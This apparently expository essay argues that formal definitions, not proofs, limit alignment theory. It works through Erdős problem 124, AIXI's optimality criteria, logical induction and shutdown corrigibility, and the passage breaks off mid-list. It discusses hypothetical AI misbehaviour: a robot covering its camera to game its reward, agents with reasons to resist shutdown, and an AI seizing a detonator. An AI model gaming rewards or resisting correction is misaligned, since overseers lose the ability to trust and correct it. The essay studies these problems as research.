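# Definitions as the bottleneck in alignment theory when proofs are automated

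## The claim that definitions, not proofs, are the hard part

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that pursue the aims their designers intend and stay under human control. In the mathematical part of the field, researchers take informal ideas about machine behaviour, such as deception or the acceptance of correction, and try to define them exactly. They hope to prove that a system of some design will never deceive its operators or will always let them switch it off, but such a proof first requires a mathematical definition of deceiving or switching off. The informal idea is the intended concept, the mathematical statement meant to capture it exactly is the formal definition, and the fit is how well the two match.

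AI systems can now prove hard theorems, and proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a proof written in a formal language, can confirm the results. Some researchers think that the main difficulty in alignment theory is finding definitions that fit, and that this progress doesn't remove it. Their position, the bottleneck claim, is easier to judge with a concrete model of an agent.

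### Agents and rewards

Alignment theorists often model an AI system as an agent in a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. A policy specifies what the agent does after each possible history of observations and actions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and theorists model the agent as maximising that number on average. An outcome here is usually a whole run of the process, and its utility is the discounted sum of its rewards. A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher average utility.

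A hypothetical cleaning robot earns a reward of 1 at every step at which the picture from a camera pointed at the floor shows no dirt. The floor starts dirty. The robot can wait, which changes nothing, sweep, which cleans the floor with probability 0.8 and otherwise changes nothing, or drop a cloth over the camera, which always hides the dirt. Once the picture is free of dirt, it stays that way. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

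A clean picture forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and waiting forever is worth 0. The value V of sweeping until the floor is clean satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), so V is about 8.78. Covering the camera is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the optimal policy is to cover the camera.

The arithmetic is correct. The designer's intended concept was a clean floor, but the formal definition was a picture without dirt. The covered camera is a counterexample because it satisfies the definition even though the floor is not clean.

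### Which step a proof assistant checks

To argue that a real system is safe, one formally defines the intended concept, proves a theorem from the definition, and applies the theorem to the system. The definition has to fit the concept, the theorem has to follow from the definition, and the system has to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, which has to be checked by measurement. For example, a theorem might assume that a cleaning robot's broom works four times in five when it actually works half the time. A proof assistant such as Lean checks only that the theorem follows from the definition. Lean would certify that covering the robot's camera scores higher than sweeping. If someone had defined "the floor is clean" as "the picture shows no dirt", Lean would also certify that the optimal policy always ends with a clean floor, even though that policy covers the camera instead of sweeping.

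*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, separates checking a proof from checking that the formal statement is faithful to the original problem. Its benchmark asks AI systems to prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 open conjectures associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A program called Comparator accepts an answer only if it proves the identical statement, leaves unchanged every definition on which the statement depends, and uses only the permitted axioms. A model therefore cannot pass by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial. But Comparator cannot check whether the official Lean statement expresses the original problem. Software had translated 18 of the conjectures into Lean, and Bloom read each of those statements himself to confirm that it was faithful.

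The definition of a single word can determine whether a conjecture is true. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier proof-search agent, run by Tsoukalas and colleagues, that worked on Erdős problem 741, part of which concerns the density of a set of integers. Density is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set. That limit may not exist, so mathematicians also use upper density, the highest limiting value of that share, and lower density, the lowest. The problem's wording can reasonably be read as meaning any of the three. The agent disproved the conjecture for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remained open.

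### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved an Erdős problem that had been open for almost thirty years. The solution was correct, but Erdős had probably meant to ask a different question.

The problem concerns a few whole-number bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Each base d yields a set of numbers that are sums of distinct powers of d. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer can be written as a sum of these numbers, using at most one from each base. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, an entry in the company's library of conjectures written in Lean, gives two versions. The version that Aristotle proved allows the power d⁰, which is 1. The other, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li,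 allows only powers from dᵏ upwards, where k is at least 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor.

Allowing the number 1 makes the problem easy. Brown's criterion, a known result, says that if a list of positive integers in ascending order, repeats permitted, begins with 1 and every entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it, then every positive integer is a sum of entries from the list. Here the list contains all the powers of all the bases. For any entry x and each base d, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so summing over the bases gives at least x − 1, and Brown's criterion applies. Without the number 1, the list begins with 3 or more and the criterion fails at the first entry.

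Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis and that nobody noticed until Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on Lean Zulip, a forum for users of Lean, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, replied that it matched a question Erdős had asked in two problem collections of 1997, but that this was the easier version and the solution appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. Bloom thought that Erdős might simply have miswritten the question, though he called this pure speculation, and nobody can settle what Erdős meant because he died in 1996.

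If Tao and Bloom are right, the Lean code accurately translated an English sentence that misstated the intended idea. Finding the error took people who knew the 1996 paper, because comparing the code with the sentence would not have exposed it. The prover helped, since its suspiciously short proof led people to recheck the wording. Fast proving can reveal that a definition is too easy to satisfy, but it cannot certify that a definition is right.

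### How far proof automation has come

Provers have since gone far beyond problem 124. In May 2026 an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which answers Erdős's famous question about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog *Computational Complexity*. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of short logical conditions, and held that any algorithm for it needs time exponential in the number n of variables. According to Aaronson (2026), the model's algorithm takes time of roughly exp(n/√log n), which grows more slowly than any exponential. Twenty-five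 Fields Medal winners had already responded to AI's progress in a declaration that Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems but objected that solving them is only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

Even for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, someone had to read the formal statement. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the announced theorem and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with a weaker but still subexponential bound. Szeider also calculated that the new algorithm begins to differ from trying every possibility only on inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. "Subexponential" has an exact and useful definition, but a reader who took it to mean "fast in practice"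 would misunderstand what the theorem proves.

The medallists' complaint is about the purpose of mathematics, on which mathematicians disagree. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind answered that standards of understanding have always changed with new methods, and that groups of mathematicians can work out afterwards what an AI-made proof means. The bottleneck claim holds on either view, because even someone who wants only a safe machine, and doesn't value understanding for its own sake, needs the theorem to be about safety.

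### The argument and its two versions

The bottleneck claim is an argument with the following steps.

1. A mathematical guarantee about an AI system concerns formally defined terms, so it bears on an intended concept only as far as the definition fits.
2. A proof takes its definitions as given, so no proof about the definition alone can establish the fit.
3. For the central concepts of alignment, researchers do not yet have definitions that fit well enough to rely on.
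4. Automated provers supply proofs of statements that someone has already written down.
5. Therefore faster proving leaves the main difficulty of alignment theory in place.
6. Finding definitions and judging their fit takes abilities that AI systems lack and will not gain soon.
7. Therefore human work on definitions will set the pace of alignment theory for some time.

The weak version of the claim is that proof automation does not itself supply definitions (step 5). The strong version adds that AI will not supply them soon either (step 7). Someone who thinks the models that prove theorems can also search for definitions could accept the weak version and reject the strong one.

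Most of the weak version is close to a truism. A prover needs a statement to prove, and problem 124 shows what happens when that statement is wrong. Step 3 is the part that could be false. If good definitions of deception or corrigibility already existed, or were easy to write, then proofs would be the bottleneck and automating them would solve most of the problem. Only the record of attempted definitions can settle whether this is the case. The strong version adds a forecast about AI, and such forecasts go out of date quickly.

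The whole argument also takes for granted that alignment needs mathematical guarantees. Engineers often make things work without any.

### What a definition has to do

In his 2022 essay *Why Agent Foundations?*, alignment researcher John Wentworth explains why a roughly fitting definition is not enough. He starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a stand-in measure stops being a good measure once people or machines optimise for it. In the standard story, planners rewarded a Soviet factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones, then rewarded it for total weight and got lumps of steel. The problem is worse for an AI system trained to produce what human judges label as good, because a powerful optimiser will find outputs that look good to the judges but aren't.

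Wentworth denies that every measure has to fail in this way. He imagines engineers who want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio. They arrange for the radio emissions to have zero correlation with the internal signals, but an adversary still recovers information by using more elaborate statistics. This is possible because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability and Y is X squared, their correlation is zero, yet anyone who sees Y knows whether X is 0. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, is zero exactly when two variables are statistically independent (for X and Y it is about 0.92 bits). If the engineers instead ensure zero mutual information between the emissions and the internal signals, no adversary can learn anything about the signals by analyzing the emissions.

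Wentworth calls a formulation that holds up under that sort of pressure a "true name". He thinks alignment needs true names for human values or for substitutes such as corrigibility, and also for optimisers and goals, so that researchers could inspect a trained system for aims that nobody intended. His example of zero mutual information has limits. The condition rules out a leak by radio, but a device can also leak through its power supply, and somebody has to establish that the physical device meets the condition. Still, the example shows that a definition can be good enough to withstand an adversary, which many people doubt.

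In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. He said the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (meaning that it allows many general laws or theorems), and as simple as the other requirements permit. Temperature, for example, is an explication of warmth. Zoologists' concept of a fish excludes whales, which the everyday word once included, and this makes it more fruitful because more general statements are true of the remaining animals. Carnap concluded that an explication can be more or less satisfactory but never strictly right or wrong, because the original concept is vague.

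The definition of a clean floor as a picture without dirt is exact and simple, and it is usually similar to the intended concept. It does reasonably well by Carnap's standard of similarity, which requires only that the new concept serve in most cases where people had used the old one. That standard is too weak for an optimising agent. The robot chose one of the rare cases where the definition and the intended concept differ, because the reward was higher there. Wentworth in effect demands similarity in the cases an optimiser will seek out, including those nobody has thought of yet.

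Proofs can help show whether a definition is fruitful. Wentworth's test for a true name is to show, by mathematics and by experiment, that systems satisfying it also have the other properties people expect of the concept. Such theorems are evidence about whether the definition fits the concept, though they cannot establish that it does. A definition of deception would immediately lose credibility if it implied that a thermostat deceives its owner.

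In pure mathematics, a definition is judged mostly by how fruitful it is. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, gives an example from his own career. He ranks Theorem 0.5 in an old preprint on Garside categories, a topic in algebra, as his second-best result, and says that its proof takes a few pages of ordinary group theory. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to state. One of those concepts, Definition 9.3, later became the key ingredient in his proof of a long-standing conjecture, and that proof earned him his reputation. Bessis also quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze on his work on geometric objects called diamonds. Scholze needed up to a year to find the right name for them and another two or three to settle on the correct definition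 among many close variants, and he found the definitions far harder than the proofs.

These cases support the weak version better than the strong one. While writing up Definition 9.3, Bessis found that it was essentially equivalent to a construction already known in a distant branch of mathematics, and he thinks a good language model might have spotted the resemblance early. He expects machines to eventually surpass people at building concepts, though not as a simple continuation of present trends.

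Another difference is that a definition of corrigibility has to match something outside mathematics, whereas Definition 9.3 had to organise a body of algebra and proved its worth when the theorems came easily. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, writes in the 2025 essay *Agent foundations* that the field uses mathematical methods to understand a real phenomenon and is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair cites computation as a hopeful precedent, because once Alan Turing and others had a definition that captured it, theorists could make progress without checking against physical machines. In a long comment under the essay, a critic replies that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that happened to formalise neatly, and that people remember it because the failures left no trace. If the critic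 is right, the search for a definition may never end for some concepts, in which case a better searcher, human or machine, would not help.

adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, warns that a formal model can look so much more serious than the vague intuition beneath it that researchers forget which of the two they care about. On this view, the goal is "deconfusion", a clearer grasp of the problem, and formalism is a tool for reaching it. This changes the bottleneck claim slightly, because the scarce thing is then clear thinking about the concept, and a correct formula is one sign of it.

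### How soon machines might supply definitions

Africa (2026) states the strong version of this claim in a March note, *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* Africa sorts research tasks into four categories by how easily AI can take them over, based on how easy the output is to verify, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the work must combine.

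| Category | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical execution | Proving a lemma when the strategy is clear | Nearly full automation within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work within a domain | Finding a new proof strategy or algorithm | Continued gains, with mathematics perhaps behind machine learning |
| C. Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | Roughly a twofold improvement, with no step change within 18 months |
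| D. Conceptual and strategic judgement | Deciding what the field should work on | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa places the main bottleneck in category C. He says AI can propose twenty formalizations of a concern, but a person still has to judge which of them captures it. This forecast is consistent with step 2 of the argument. A model can practise millions of times against an automatic proof checker, but no such checker exists for whether a formalization captures the concern. Africa therefore says better verification would do most to change his mind, for example tools that quickly turn a formalization into predictions that researchers can test.

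Africa's evidence for the bottleneck is mostly testimony. Three of the five research agendas he considered state that the right precise questions have not been found, and he describes the quantitative evidence on formalization as thin. His forecast for mathematics also soon looked too slow. He tentatively expected the automation of well-scoped theoretical work to come 6 to 12 months after that of machine-learning experiments, which, combined with his date for category A, implies 2027 or early 2028. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a new algorithm and so a category B result, came seven months after he wrote. An error about proofs is a reason to be less confident in his 18-month figure, though it does not imply an error about definitions. He also allowed for sudden jumps.

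Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who has taken leave from mathematics to work at Google DeepMind, suggested in his medal lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that AI will be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. According to Plus Magazine, he expects it to propose conjectures and "insightful definitions" as well as proofs. His prediction contradicts the strong version of the claim as applied to mathematics. It could come true there well before it does in alignment, where a definition can lead to many elegant theorems and still fail to rule out an AI that covers the camera.

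## Ideal reasoners: an optimality criterion that proved empty and a criterion that lasted

Theorists often try to define ideal action or ideal belief before asking whether a powerful machine is safe. Two such formal definitions fared differently once people started proving theorems about them.

### AIXI and Pareto optimality

AIXI is an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It starts out knowing only that some computer program could simulate its surroundings. An environment, in this setting, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any history. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives each environment ν a positive weight w(ν), called its prior. The usual weight is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν, so simple environments count for more. If V(π, ν) is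 the value of policy π in environment ν, AIXI follows the policy that maximises the weighted sum

Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

over all the environments. No computer can carry out this calculation, so AIXI serves only as a theoretical standard.

Calling AIXI ideal requires a definition of "ideal". No policy is best in every environment, because a policy tailored to one does badly in another. Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* uses Pareto optimality, a notion from economics. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

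Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal takes a few lines. Suppose some policy did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. All the weights are positive, so that policy's weighted sum would be higher than AIXI's. But AIXI has the highest weighted sum by definition, so no such policy exists. Hutter described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent but did not claim it was sufficient.

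### Why every policy passes

Thirteen years later, Jan Leike and Hutter proved in four steps that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments (*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, 2015).

1. Suppose a policy π is not Pareto optimal. Then a rival does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one.
2. The two policies must act differently somewhere, or they would earn the same rewards everywhere. Take the shortest history that both could produce and after which they choose different actions.
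3. Construct an environment that replays the observations and rewards of that history whatever the agent does. If the agent then takes the action that π would take, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it takes any other action, it receives 0 forever.
4. Both policies earn the same rewards up to that point, after which π earns the maximum and the rival earns nothing. The rival therefore does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts step 1.

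The constructed environment belongs to the class, even if no program can compute π, because a program that simulates the environment has to store only a finite history and one action.

For example, a cleaning robot could wait forever in front of a dirty floor. A rival that sweeps at the first step does far better in that room. But another computable environment gives a reward of 1 at every step to a robot whose first action is to wait, and 0 to any other robot. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward there is 10 for waiting and 0 for sweeping. Every possible rival does worse than the waiting robot in some environment of this kind, so waiting forever is Pareto optimal.

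Pareto optimality is therefore a trivial definition in this setting, meaning that everything in its domain satisfies it. The intended concept was acting well in an unknown environment, but under this definition, doing well in a single perverse environment can make up for doing badly in all the ordinary ones. Hutter's 2002 theorem is still correct, and a proof assistant would accept it, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from a robot that does nothing. Defining an agent as something that "maximises some utility function" has a similar problem.

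### Dogmatic priors

The obvious repair is to weight the environments, so that a loss in one strange environment cannot cancel gains in thousands of plausible ones. Hutter had already proposed this in 2002 as balanced Pareto optimality, which requires the highest possible weighted sum across environments. That definition does exclude policies, but it depends on the weights, which depend on the programming language (formally, the universal Turing machine) used to measure program length.

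The choice of programming language matters little for pure prediction. A fixed-length compiler can translate programs from one language to another, so changing the language changes K by at most a constant and adds only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter showed that this limit does not hold for AIXI.

They start from any computable policy π and define an environment that behaves just as AIXI would otherwise expect while the agent follows π. After the first deviation, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call "hell". They then choose a "dogmatic prior" that gives this environment nearly all the weight. Suppose that values run from 0 to 1 and that the agent assigns 99% probability to the punishing environment and 1% to its ordinary mixture of environments. While the agent follows π, both predict the same observations, so no evidence changes these probabilities. Deviating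 has an expected value of at most about 0.01, even if it would earn the maximum reward under the ordinary mixture. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as the expected value of doing so is higher than that.

Such an agent may never explore. On a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets every third bit right, although random guessing gets half of them right. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not what would have followed from the actions it avoids.

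Other priors cause different problems. Under Leike and Hutter's indifference prior, every policy is optimal for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps. The prior comes from a language in which every program begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. Averaged over all possible strings, no action leads to better results than any other. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, from acting at all.

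### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

These results also undermine a well-known definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is the same weighted sum that AIXI maximises, so AIXI gets the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same programming language.

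If the languages differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum. For any version of AIXI, we can define an environment that pays 0 forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action and 1 forever if it starts with any other. If the scale gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable policy, including "do nothing", can be made to score arbitrarily close to the maximum by choosing the right language.

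Leike and Hutter agree that their languages are unnatural, but repairing the definition of optimality by excluding them requires a definition of a natural language, and they knew of none that worked. In 2010 Markus Müller had tried to rank languages by how briefly each can simulate the others, and found that the stable ranking he was looking for does not exist. One could instead require a short compiler to and from some reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference. The requirement is also weak, because in the example with 99% belief in hell, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run a program of the reference language.

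Leike and Hutter went through the other notions of optimality that theorists had proposed for such agents and found a problem with each.

| Notion of optimality | What it requires | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest value in the actual environment | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy has it |
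| Balanced Pareto optimality | The highest weighted sum of values | It depends on the programming language |
| Self-optimisation | Average reward approaches the best possible in every environment | No policy achieves it for all computable environments |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap to the best possible value shrinks to zero over time | Impossible for all computable environments |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The gap shrinks to zero when averaged over time | AIXI lacks it, and an agent can achieve it in a trap |

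They considered weak asymptotic optimality the only notion in the table that was both achievable and non-trivial, but they doubted it was a good criterion. It compares an agent with the best it could do from its current position, so a robot that has fallen down a lift shaft, where every action earns 0, meets the criterion perfectly from then on. BayesExp, an agent known to be weakly asymptotically optimal, must also take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. The paper ends with the question of what would be a good optimality criterion for generally intelligent agents.

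Later work has partly answered this by changing the agent. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, makes AIXI's failure to converge on optimal action less serious. In Thompson sampling, an agent acts for a time as if one randomly drawn hypothesis were true. Kim (2026) introduces another agent, AIQI, in *A Model-Free Universal AI* and proves that it comes within a small margin of optimal in the long run. The proof assumes a "grain of truth", which roughly means that the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the truth.

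The intelligence measure is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as the upper bound, and says the main difficulty is that neither is computable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects justifying the weights by Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. The essay *responses to all criticisms of aixi* defends AIXI as a basis for alignment research. It grants that many criticisms are roughly correct but finds them "insufficiently formal", and calls for exact accounts of where the model fails because these are likely to be useful. Leike and Hutter's theorems provide such an account by tracing the failure to a lack of exploration, which preserves any bias in the prior.

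### Probabilities for unproved statements

Someone who has never computed the 87,653rd digit of π should presumably assign a probability of about 10% to its being a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Logical uncertainty is researchers' term for uncertainty that more thinking could remove without any new observation. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

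Nobody was sure what would count as a solution, so researchers made lists of desiderata, the conditions that any acceptable method should meet. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, collected seventeen of them. The team worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the alignment of AI. Their collection includes these conditions:

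- A program can compute the probabilities and refine them over time.
- In the limit of unlimited thinking, the probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability.
- Where nothing better is known, a statement's probability matches how often similar statements are true.
- The reasoner is never certain of a statement that lacks a proof.
- As the reasoner checks more and more instances of a true general law, its belief in the law approaches certainty. This is Gaifman inductivity, after the logician Haim Gaifman.
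- In practice, nobody can make a series of bets against the reasoner that is sure to win.

Computability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity each sound reasonable, but no method can satisfy all three. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) trace a closely related conflict to a theorem of Alfred Tarski. Simple sums have proofs or disproofs, so the true ones get probability 1 and the false ones 0. Suppose that the probability of a general law is the limit of the probability that its first n instances all hold. Then every true law about simple sums gets 1 and every false one gets 0, and the same happens for statements of greater complexity. The probabilities would pick out exactly the truths of arithmetic. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that, so no program can either.

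Earlier proposals met some of the conditions by giving up others. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter and colleagues, 2012) constructs probabilities that satisfy Gaifman's condition and avoid unfounded certainty, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program can even approximate them. Demski's 2012 algorithm is computable and coherent in the limit. A method with both properties can still be useless in practice, because it may give a statement bad probabilities until a proof is found.

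### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues made the betting condition exact. Philosophers had long used "Dutch books", sets of bets that guarantee a loss, to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability. The traditional argument demands too much here, because a bookmaker can win by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner hasn't worked out yet. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limited the bookmaker's computing power.

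"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day. A "deductive process" publishes more theorems every day. A trader is a strategy that places orders each day in response to the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

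On each day, the possible values of a trader's holdings are those consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the proof appears and gains 50 cents a day from then on, so the market fails the criterion. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, and a share in A costs 20 cents and a share in B costs 30 cents. Ten of each cost $5 in total. Once the process has published "A or B", they are worth at least $10 in every case that the published sentences leave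 open.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm lists all efficient traders, limits each one's budget, gives traders later in the list less weight, and combines them into a single trader. Each day it searches for prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing.

Self-reference could have made the search impossible. A sentence can be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, and if traders could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, no price would be stable. The definition therefore requires traders' orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

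### What follows from the criterion

The designers built in only two of the seventeen desiderata, computability and resistance to exploitation through betting, and proved that ten more follow. The proofs all show that if the prices lacked the desired property, an efficient trader could exploit them, which the criterion rules out.

Prices must settle down, because if the price of a sentence fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader that never holds more than one share could buy low and sell high each time and gain without limit. The reasoner also never dismisses a sentence that has no disproof. If the price of such a sentence sank to zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. It would spend at most $1 and end up with an unlimited number of shares that might each be worth $1.

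Other consequences include the following:

- The limiting prices obey the laws of probability.
- If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are.
- If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they look, the probability that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10% on day n.
- The reasoner learns that mutually exclusive statements have probabilities adding up to at most 1, often long before it can prove either.
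- A logical inductor that adopts a new axiom is still a logical inductor.
- The reasoner has accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities, and it trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones.

The criterion cannot require Gaifman inductivity. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no proof that it does so for every input. A logical inductor learns to expect one of these outputs for each input, long before the program could finish running. But its probability that this holds for all inputs stays below 1 forever, because the general claim has no proof.

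### Limits and later reception

Most of the guarantees hold only in the long run. A logical inductor's prices can be absurd for any finite number of days, and no program can compute how long to wait before the price of a given theorem is reliably high. Anyone with such a program could decide which statements are theorems, which is impossible for any theory rich enough to describe computation. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm has an "abysmal runtime", and in the abridged version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), they call it a partial solution. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), describes the algorithm as computable "though inefficient".

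The criterion also leaves out things an agent would need. A logical inductor cannot focus its computation on the questions that matter for a decision. It is also not guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. An agent that follows fixed rules needs such answers when it compares the action it will take with the ones it won't.

Later authors treat the criterion as a starting point. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty, then takes up a related problem about claims that no observation can settle. *Math for AI safety* (2026) connects it to programs that each cooperate only if they can prove the other will. Proof gives such a program a yes or a no, whereas a logical inductor would give it a degree of confidence while the search for a proof continues.

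Mercier and colleagues want a single computable assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic, and they think no existing framework is fully satisfying. When they weaken the usual conditions in the most natural way, they get probabilities that arithmetic can define but no program can compute. Logical induction doesn't remove this obstacle, because a program can compute each day's prices but not the limit they approach.

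### Why the two criteria fared differently

A first test of any definition is whether some things satisfy it and others don't. The logical induction criterion passes, since Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a market that meets it, and a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever does not. Pareto optimality fails the test in AIXI's class of environments because every policy satisfies it. Nobody published a proof of this until 2015, although the proof fits on a page and might be within reach of an automated prover asked to find a policy that isn't Pareto optimal.

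Both theories also contain an arbitrary choice. AIXI needs a programming language, and the logical induction algorithm needs an ordering of the traders. The ordering affects how quickly the algorithm learns, and different logical inductors can settle on different probabilities for statements that nobody can prove or refute. But the properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved hold for every logical inductor. The deductive process outputs its theorems whatever the reasoner believes, so evidence against mistaken prices eventually appears. AIXI sees only the results of its own actions, and a bad prior can keep it from ever taking the action that would correct that prior.

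The theorems about logical inductors are good evidence that the criterion fits what researchers had in mind, because they had wanted most of the proven properties for decades before anyone stated it. These properties were also unusually easy to state exactly, since the beliefs are numbers and the facts they concern are mathematical. Even so, Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about whether a property that holds only in the limit is the one they wanted.

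## Corrigibility as accepting shutdown: ten years of changing definitions

A corrigible AI system lets the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down. Theorists have revised the requirements for corrigibility several times since 2015. Most formal work has focused on shutdown, which is the crudest kind of correction and the easiest to model.

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because the agent can't pursue the goal once it is off. A robot that is switched off can't clean the floor, for example. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) considers a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI would have to gain control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before misbehaving, but this might be only slightly harder for a very intelligent machine. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent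 to the detonation, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

### The 2015 desiderata

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues named the property and described it broadly. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself and builds new systems.

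They then studied a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have written a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and a second one, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a utility function U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
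3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
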